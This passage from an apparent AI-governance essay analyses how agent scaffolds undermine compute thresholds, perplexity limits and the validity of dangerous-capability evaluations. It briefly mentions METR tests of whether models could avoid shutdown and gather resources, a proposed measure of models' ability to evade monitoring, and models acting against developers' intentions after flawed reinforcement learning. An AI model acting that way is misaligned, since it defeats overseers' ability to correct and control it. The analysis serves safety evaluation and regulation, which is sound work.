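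A trend in one field may not hold in another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. They can also check many hacking tasks but not most laboratory work, so a doubling time of 3.6 months is a more reasonable assumption for cyberattacks than for biology.

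Success on tests also overstates what agents do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's internal horizon grew as fast as the trend, a factor of 33 would mean that real work lags the tests by about 18 months, but Naam finds that it has grown more slowly. The lag could be shorter for an attacker, who may be able to choose targets where the work resembles a test, with a clear goal and immediate feedback.

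### Private scaffolds

The procedure measures the best scaffold the forecaster can obtain, which may not be the best one in existence. Developers, governments and criminal groups can build scaffolds and keep them private. AISI's improved hacking scaffold, for example, is an internal tool. The measured $k$ is therefore a minimum, and the true crossing may come earlier than publicly forecast.

Outsiders learn little about companies' internal scaffolds, even when a developer cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. A forecaster without that access can't check how much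 of the acceleration came from Anthropic's models and how much from its internal software.

A developer could reveal the size of the gap without revealing its scaffold. An evaluator could run the same model in the internal scaffold and in a public reference scaffold, with the same tasks and budget, and publish only the ratio of the two horizons. Until such ratios are published, a forecast should include a case in which a private scaffold does substantially better than the public ones. If the private scaffold doubled the horizon, the crossing would come another 3.6 months sooner.

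### Sudden jumps

The formulas also assume that progress is smooth. AISI saw a jump in 2026 between two checkpoints, or versions, of Mythos Preview. The later one completed the harder of AISI's two simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A new scaffold could produce a similar jump in models already in use, without any release that would prompt evaluators to test them again.

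Teams of agents are a plausible cause. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but most months-long projects are collections of shorter tasks. Once agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, a scaffold that assigned the parts to different agents might let them make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it did work, $k$ would stay near 1 for years and then rise steeply once models passed a certain level, and extrapolating from earlier gaps would not predict the rise.

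Forecasters can also easily overreact to an apparent jump. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about 5 for the previous leader, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. That 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

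A forecaster can calculate how large a jump would cause an immediate crossing, $H^*/H_0$, instead of predicting jumps. In the example above, it is 160/27, or about 6. No public comparison of two competent scaffolds for software tasks has shown a gain anywhere near that large, so an immediate crossing seems unlikely. After two more doublings of the reference horizon, which would take about seven months at the current pace, a scaffold would need to improve the horizon by only a factor of 1.5.

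## What does scaffold progress do to thresholds set in training compute?

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Scaffold progress doesn't add to a model's training compute, so it doesn't bring the model closer to either threshold. A forecaster can revise a formula when agents improve faster than expected, but a statutory threshold stays the same until someone amends it.

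### What the rules count

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, and its compute threshold applies to the model. The Act's explanatory recitals describe a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

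The presumption applies only to models above the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as equally risky. The annex that guides such decisions includes the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to", so a scaffold can affect them. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

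The recitals count all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If another company modifies the model later, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat that company as a new provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, far more than a typical customer would use. Building a scaffold around the model uses no training compute.

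California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications" by the developer. The wording leaves it unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute from the original run. Even if a court called a scaffold a material modification, it would add little to the total, because writing a scaffold takes hardly any compute.

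SB 53 also has a revenue test. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell California about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used the cost of computing to decide which developers it covered. Amendments replaced that with SB 53's $500 million revenue test and brought the act's other definitions close to SB 53's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups a newer Illinois law with these two.

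| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Over $500 million |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Inference compute after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Scaffold | Doesn't count, but can support a designation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

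Running a model can still add to the total if the developer does it as part of training. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts practice tasks many times, and the compute used for those attempts counts as training compute. If a user runs the same number of attempts after release, that compute doesn't count toward the total.

### How far a scaffold moves the line

Suppose a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of $G$. The training compute needed to match an unscaffolded model at the EU's line is then

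$$C = \frac{10^{25}}{G}.$$

With a scaffold that gives a gain of 5, a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP would match an unscaffolded model at the 10^25 threshold. With a gain of 20, 5×10^23 FLOP would be enough. Gains of 5 and 20 roughly span the larger gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same gains give 2×10^25 and 5×10^24. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP would therefore be below both thresholds, yet with the better scaffold it would match an unscaffolded model trained with 10^26.

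Training algorithms improve as well. If they halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed to match today's unscaffolded model at 10^25 falls like this:

| Scaffold gain | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 3.7×10^24 | 1.4×10^24 |
| 5 | 2×10^24 | 7.4×10^23 | 2.8×10^23 |
| 20 | 5×10^23 | 1.9×10^23 | 6.9×10^22 |

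The last figure is below even the 10^23 FLOP at which a model starts to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. In this calculation, a scaffold with a gain of 5 is equivalent to about 20 months of algorithmic progress, and a scaffold with a gain of 20 is equivalent to about three years.

The lower rows probably overstate the problem. They multiply the two gains, which overlap when models learn to do what a scaffold did for them. Some of the enhancements behind the range of 5 to 20 involved fine-tuning, which the laws do count towards training compute. The range also compares enhanced models with plain ones, whereas almost everyone now uses some scaffold. If the best scaffold is worth only a factor of 1.5 over an ordinary one, a model trained with 6.7×10^24 FLOP and the best scaffold matches one trained with 10^25 FLOP and an ordinary scaffold, so the effective threshold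 hardly changes. On the other hand, the gain has no finite value for dangerous tasks that a model can't do at all without tools.

### Fixed dangers and moving leads

Developers whose models are above the compute threshold can use the same scaffold. If it multiplies effective compute by 5, a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP performs like an unscaffolded model trained with 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 performs like an unscaffolded one trained with 5×10^26. The larger model still has 50 times the effective compute of the smaller one.

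Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to cover the most capable models, a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves the threshold working as well as before, but if they want to cover every model that can do some particular harm, the threshold works less well with each scaffold improvement. If that harm becomes possible at effective compute $D$, the training compute required is $D/G$, which falls as $G$ rises, whatever the leading developers do. Chess engines showed the same difference between reaching a fixed, older level of play and reaching the newest one.

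Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name the two effects of a given performance becoming cheaper to train. Under the access effect, more people can afford that performance. Under the performance effect, everyone who already had a computing budget gets more performance from it. Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers should look for new dangers and share what they find, and that governments should use the time before those dangers become widespread to prepare for them.

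A published scaffold can spread capabilities faster than cheaper training does. Even after training becomes ten times cheaper, somebody still has to train a model, whereas a scaffold, once published, works immediately with existing models, including open-weight models that anyone can download. The access effect, in which more people gain a given capability, can therefore arrive within days and reach people who could never train a model themselves. If a developer keeps its scaffold private, almost all of the benefit goes to that developer.

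The lead also stays constant only if the scaffold multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Suppose a large model has a 50-fold lead over a small one, and the scaffold multiplies the small model's effective compute by 5 but the large one's by only 2, because the large model can already do more of the scaffold's work itself. The lead shrinks to 20-fold. If only the large model can use the scaffold well, as happened with elaborate scaffolds on ProgramBench, a fivefold gain widens the lead to 250-fold. Bug-fixing results look more like the first case, in which the lead shrinks. Even a large lead gives little protection against a harm that needs only a fixed level of skill, unless the leaders use their better models for defence.

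### Is compute still a useful first filter?

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds, as governments have written them, will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker points out that developers can improve a finished model with tools, better prompts or several attempts at each answer, none of which counts toward its training FLOP. Small models also keep overtaking older large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

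That example shows a smaller drop in training compute than in model size, because Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual approximation of $6ND$, the Llama model took about 7×10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4×10^24, around five times as much. Still, a fivefold reduction between models released less than a year apart is a large change for a fixed compute threshold to accommodate.

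Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test. The number is easy to calculate, and an outsider can check it against the chips used. Training compute also tends to rise with capability. They would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards each model needs.

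The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Hooker proposes thresholds that change with the models released in a given period, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add further measures. Hooker disagrees with them mainly about how useful an unadjusted threshold is in the meantime.

For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that is caught has to run some tests and write a report, whereas the developer of a dangerous model that is missed has no legal duty to test it. Better scaffolds and algorithms make the filter miss dangerous models more often, so Heim and Koessler's defence works only if regulators keep lowering the threshold or have another way to catch models below it. The EU has both powers. In California, the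 Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Evidence from December 2026 suggests that the American threshold was already too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

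If so, one large model could make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but it wouldn't have to report incidents involving many of its other models, because that duty covers only frontier models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish blamed exclusive reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving July's Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. This explanation would hold if the OpenAI models involved were below the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training figures.

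McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, so the disclosure is evidence about model progress and doesn't show how much scaffolds contributed. For a regulator, though, the effects of model and scaffold progress combine. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, and it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a tenfold cut offsets about 28 months of algorithmic progress. If scaffold progress since the original threshold was set is also equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, the cut offsets that gain and only another 8 months of algorithmic progress.

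### Ord on computation after training

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift of spending from training to inference could make governance by training-compute thresholds completely unworkable. The effect depends largely on whether the inference happens after release or during training. Users who buy extra inference after release can get a model below the threshold to perform like one above it. The effects are less clear if developers use inference during training, for example to generate better training examples for the next model. Some of that computation would count towards a threshold, and the process might become a form of self-improvement.

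Jones found that a program for the board game Hex could play equally well with a tenth of the training compute if it used 15 times as much compute during play. If roughly the same ratio held for agents, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could, after release, match one trained with 10^25 FLOP by using 15 times as much compute to run. Nobody has established such a ratio for dangerous tasks.

The running cost offers some protection, because someone who pays 15 times as much per task can run only a fifteenth as many copies on the same budget. This limits mass fraud, which has to be cheap per victim, much more than a single break-in, where the attacker needs to succeed only once. Ord's argument is therefore most worrying for rare, high-value attacks.

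### Other places to draw the line

A law could attach duties to what a model can do. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already allows this in principle, because compute only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities and regulators can establish them by testing. A capability threshold responds to scaffold progress if the testers use good scaffolds, but the law then has to specify the scaffold and the budget. Suppose duties begin at a time horizon of 100 hours on hacking tasks, and the best scaffold multiplies horizons by 1.5. A model that manages between 67 and 100 hours in the reference scaffold would then be covered only if it were tested in the best one. An outsider could also push a released model over the threshold with a new scaffold, and the law would have to specify whether the model's developer is responsible. Nobody can run such a test before training, so it can't replace compute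 as an early warning.

Duties could instead depend on the size of the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favours covering companies based on their overall AI activity, such as spending on research and development, rather than the properties of one model. A large developer's models would then stay in scope whatever scaffolds or training methods it used, and the rules could reach models it uses only internally. However, they would miss a small firm with an excellent scaffold around an open-weight model. Revenue is a poorer measure of size than spending, since a well-funded laboratory may have no product yet. California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers with both large revenue and large compute, so a developer below either threshold avoids them. If meeting either threshold were enough, a high-revenue company's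 model would stay covered even if it took little compute to train.

A third option is to regulate the deployed system as a whole, including its model, scaffold and permissions. The EU does this for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, regardless of training compute. In principle this fits agents best, because it regulates the system that acts. But a regulator would face thousands of combinations that change every week, and criminals would not register their systems. Regulation that starts at deployment can also come too late. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

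California may move away from a single trigger. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing at every stage could detect a scaffold that makes an existing model dangerous. Small firms whose products pose little risk would bear part of the cost, unless the standards scale with capability. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

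Training compute is known early but doesn't account for scaffolds, while a capability test can include scaffolds but comes late. Using a compute threshold first and a capability test second, with a company-size threshold to catch efficient models from large developers, would leave a smaller gap than any one of these triggers alone. The main remaining gap would be a small group that combines an open-weight model with a private scaffold, which no threshold on developers can cover.

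### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, for limits that AI companies would set themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict text. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen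 to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity is another way of stating the loss $L$ that Ho and colleagues used. For a document of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is just $L$. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), this fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

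Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as a limit, because it falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger predictor from the same number of FLOP. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee who made a similar point, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

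But the formula doesn't account for scaffolds. The text is fixed in advance, and the model only assigns probabilities to it, without calling tools, trying again or acting on its own output. When a change of scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, its perplexity stayed the same. According to overfeed.news' summary, OpenAI acknowledges that even letting a model reason in writing before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity.

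Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it also leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and use tools. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the main objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

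| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, also with nearly equal losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

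Kaplan's two other objections concern how developers would respond to a loss limit. They could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, which would cost them almost nothing, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks in reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit would also encourage developers to invest in scaffolds, which improve agents without changing the measured loss.

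The score is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz notes that it depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens, and Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, at least for following one company's models over time. OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the company's products improved enormously. This is strong evidence for Kaplan's first objection, although Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement.

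In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval: 35 to 75%). A cap would therefore slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to closed models, especially since developers under a cap would put all their effort into the remaining methods and could progress faster than the past record implies.

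Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: the trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but it would reflect gains from scaffolds only if evaluators ran the model in good ones. The research measure comes closer to covering the whole agent, since a company's staff use its models inside its private scaffolds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of the share of the company's research that AI performs. Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check such figures, because outsiders can't run unreleased models.

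## How long does a dangerous-capability evaluation stay valid?

A capability test covers only the scaffolds the testers have at the time, so a better scaffold can overturn the result even if the model stays the same. This happened to a Claude Opus 4.5 result within about a week. In late November 2025, the team that runs HAL reported that the model scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing published research. On 3 December, the team declared that the same model had solved the benchmark.

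### From 42% to solved in a week

The 42% came from the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold based on Claude Code. The team spent three days checking this and confirmed a score of 78%. Carlini had also found faults in the grading, and fixing them raised the score to 95%.

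The new scaffold therefore added 36 points and the grading fixes added 17. Only the 36 points were a gain in what the agent could do. The other 17 came from marking eight tasks as correct after the team checked them by hand, and from removing one task that nobody could complete because its dataset was no longer online. The graders had wrongly rejected some answers because they accepted only a range based on three of the team's own runs, which left no room for small rounding differences when all three runs gave exactly the same number. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. These faults were much harder to notice when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored around 20%.

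The higher-scoring run, in Claude Code, cost $87, about half the $169 that HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists for the CORE-Agent run.

The previous model, Opus 4.1, makes the case stranger. It had scored 51% in CORE-Agent, the best result in that scaffold.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the score by 9 points, but changing both raises it by 27. Each 9-point decline is only four of the 45 tasks, so both declines could be chance. Still, an evaluator who tested the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new scaffold would have had no reason to expect the new combination to score 78%. One possible explanation is joint training with Claude Code. The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models but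 hindered stronger ones.

CORE-Bench doesn't test a dangerous capability, and good scaffolds for most well-studied tasks now differ by much less. But if a regulator had concluded from a score like the 42% that a model was safe, it would have had to revise that conclusion a week later.

### Calculating a validity period

The formula for when an agent reaches a dangerous time horizon also gives a validity period, because a conclusion that a model is safe expires at that point. If $m$ is the margin, meaning the dangerous horizon divided by the measured one, and $T$ is the doubling time in months, the validity period is

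$$V = T \log_2 m.$$

The right value of $T$ depends on whether the conclusion is about a released model or the developer's next one. After a developer releases a model, other people can still build better scaffolds for it, spend more on each task and, if they have the necessary access, fine-tune it. The next model can also gain from new training runs and better algorithms, so $T$ is shorter for a conclusion about that model.

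Suppose the margin is a factor of 4, or two doublings. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for progress of all kinds, a conclusion about the developer's next model lasts 7.2 months. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast scaffolds alone extend the horizon of a fixed model. If scaffolds doubled it every 12 months, the conclusion about the released model would last 24 months.

Now suppose somebody publishes a scaffold that suddenly multiplies the horizon by $g$. The period becomes

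$$V = T \log_2 \frac{m}{g}.$$

With $g = 2$, only one of the two doublings remains, so the periods fall by half, to 3.6 and 12 months. A scaffold that appears later can also shorten the period. If it appears in month 15, the released model crosses the dangerous level immediately, nine months earlier than originally calculated.

METR's measured horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, so a careful evaluator would also allow for a true horizon twice as long as measured. The table gives the margin needed for a conclusion to stay valid for six months.

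| What the margin allows for | Developer's next model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Steady progress and a sudden doubling | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Steady progress, a sudden doubling and a twofold measurement error | 12.7 | 5.7 |

So a margin of 4 is enough for the next model only if nothing unexpected happens. For the released model, it covers a sudden doubling, but not a sudden doubling and a measurement error together.

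### An evaluation with a stated time limit

Most published evaluations don't state how long their conclusions should last. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is an exception. METR examined whether OpenAI's work over the next six months could lead to AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to AI that can obtain the resources it needs to run independently and avoid being shut down.

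METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project it forward, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and OpenAI's rate of progress. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier. METR used the 97.5th percentile of these projections as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other methods of calculation would give less than 20 hours, and judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

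The formula above gives a similar answer. From the top of the 95% interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, the margin to 20 hours is a factor of 3.4, or about 1.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, the faster of the two trends METR considered, progress would use up that margin in about seven months. Subtracting the assumed two-month head start leaves five months. METR's estimate of six months is slightly longer, which is reasonable because METR put the dangerous level somewhere above 20 hours.

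Later results suggest that METR was right not to choose a much longer period. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 was close to the worst case projected for OpenAI's models. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours, so a twelve-month conclusion based on the 20-hour limit would probably have failed.

METR also checked whether a different scaffold or budget would change the result. In OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the model's estimated horizon was under an hour, though METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. For scaffolds it couldn't see, METR relied on OpenAI's statement that the company had shared any internal tools or elicitation methods known to drastically improve performance, but did not verify it independently.

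The forecast excludes exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in compute. A sudden scaffold gain like the one on CORE-Bench could also break the trend.

METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 covered further development up to a capability gain as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR came to see this limit as circular, because one has to measure a new model to know whether the old conclusion covers it. A limit in calendar time avoids this problem.

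### What developers' frameworks require

The first safety frameworks from the leading developers set fixed intervals between tests. Anthropic's, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's, from the same year, called for new tests after a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The time-based intervals mattered most for scaffolds, because scaffolds can improve without any new training.

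In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It extended the interval between rounds to six months so that they wouldn't have to rush. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The old policy had included a safety buffer of a further sixfold increase in effective compute, but Anthropic said it couldn't confidently predict with its methods what a model would do after such an increase. So the margin $m$, which the formula takes as given, may be difficult to establish.

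Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* later relied more on judgement. The May 2025 version allowed a release under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A February 2026 rewrite introduced regular Risk Reports, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model then available to the public, including older ones, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

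This schedule is frequent enough to catch gradual scaffold progress if Anthropic repeats its tests for each report. But the rules for Risk Reports set no maximum age for test results, and a new scaffold for a model already on sale doesn't by itself require a separate analysis. Anthropic could therefore use scores from an old scaffold to describe a model's risks in a new report.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible and correspond to different values of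 $T$ in the formula. The conclusion about Mythos 5.2 could remain valid for some time, even though a similar conclusion about Anthropic's research as a whole had already expired.

OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the twofold rule. It instead requires a new assessment when a significant change to an existing model's deployment, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

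OpenAI also had to revise an assessment quickly that month. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. A model at this level can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The definition therefore applies to the model in a good scaffold, so a test in a poor one couldn't rule the capability out.

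Google DeepMind's 2025 revision replaced its fixed intervals with regular testing and an alert threshold, set low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The validity formula can be used in reverse to calculate such a threshold from the time between tests. If tests take place every six months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold should be about a third of the dangerous level, or about 50 hours for a dangerous level of 160 hours.

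### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, deals with scaffolds more directly. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models, as the Act's compute threshold does, but developers who sign it agree to consider the software that others will foreseeably build around a model and the computing resources available when it runs.

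The Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the elicitation effort has to match what potential misusers could achieve and how the developer expects people to use the model. This can include adapting scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and the amount of computation per task. Testing only in a weak reference scaffold would not meet this standard if attackers had access to better ones.

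Developers must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to cover improvements made after the assessment and any ability the testers may have missed. The table above includes the same allowances, but the Code gives no numbers for them. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. A good list might include the release of a public scaffold that doubles the model's time horizon.

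The developer must update this report when there is good reason to think the argument no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include access to new tools, more inference compute and changes in how people integrate the model into AI systems. If the developer makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. If an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the developer only has to respond within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

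For a developer's most capable models, the Code also requires an update at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last report. This is sensible for a model that nobody has found new ways to use, but a developer can't know whether a new scaffold has changed the model's capabilities without some testing. The AI Office could ask for at least a short test in the best current scaffold before accepting the exception.

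### Openly released weights

If a developer finds a problem with a model it hosts on its own servers, it can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The evaluation therefore only has to stay valid until the next test, plus the time needed to respond. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible measures, but neither can remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Those people can also fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and run it in any scaffold.

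An evaluation of an open-weight model must therefore stay valid for as long as people might misuse the model. If scaffolds doubled the horizon every year for five years, the developer would need a 32-fold margin at release. Regular retests could still be used to warn potential victims, but they couldn't undo the release.

A factor of 32 may be too pessimistic, because a fixed model's performance probably can't keep improving at a constant rate. At some point, the scaffold will already make good use of everything the model can do. If scaffolds, fine-tuning and larger budgets could never add more than a factor of 10, a margin above 10 would last indefinitely. Nobody knows this upper limit, and teams of agents might raise it.

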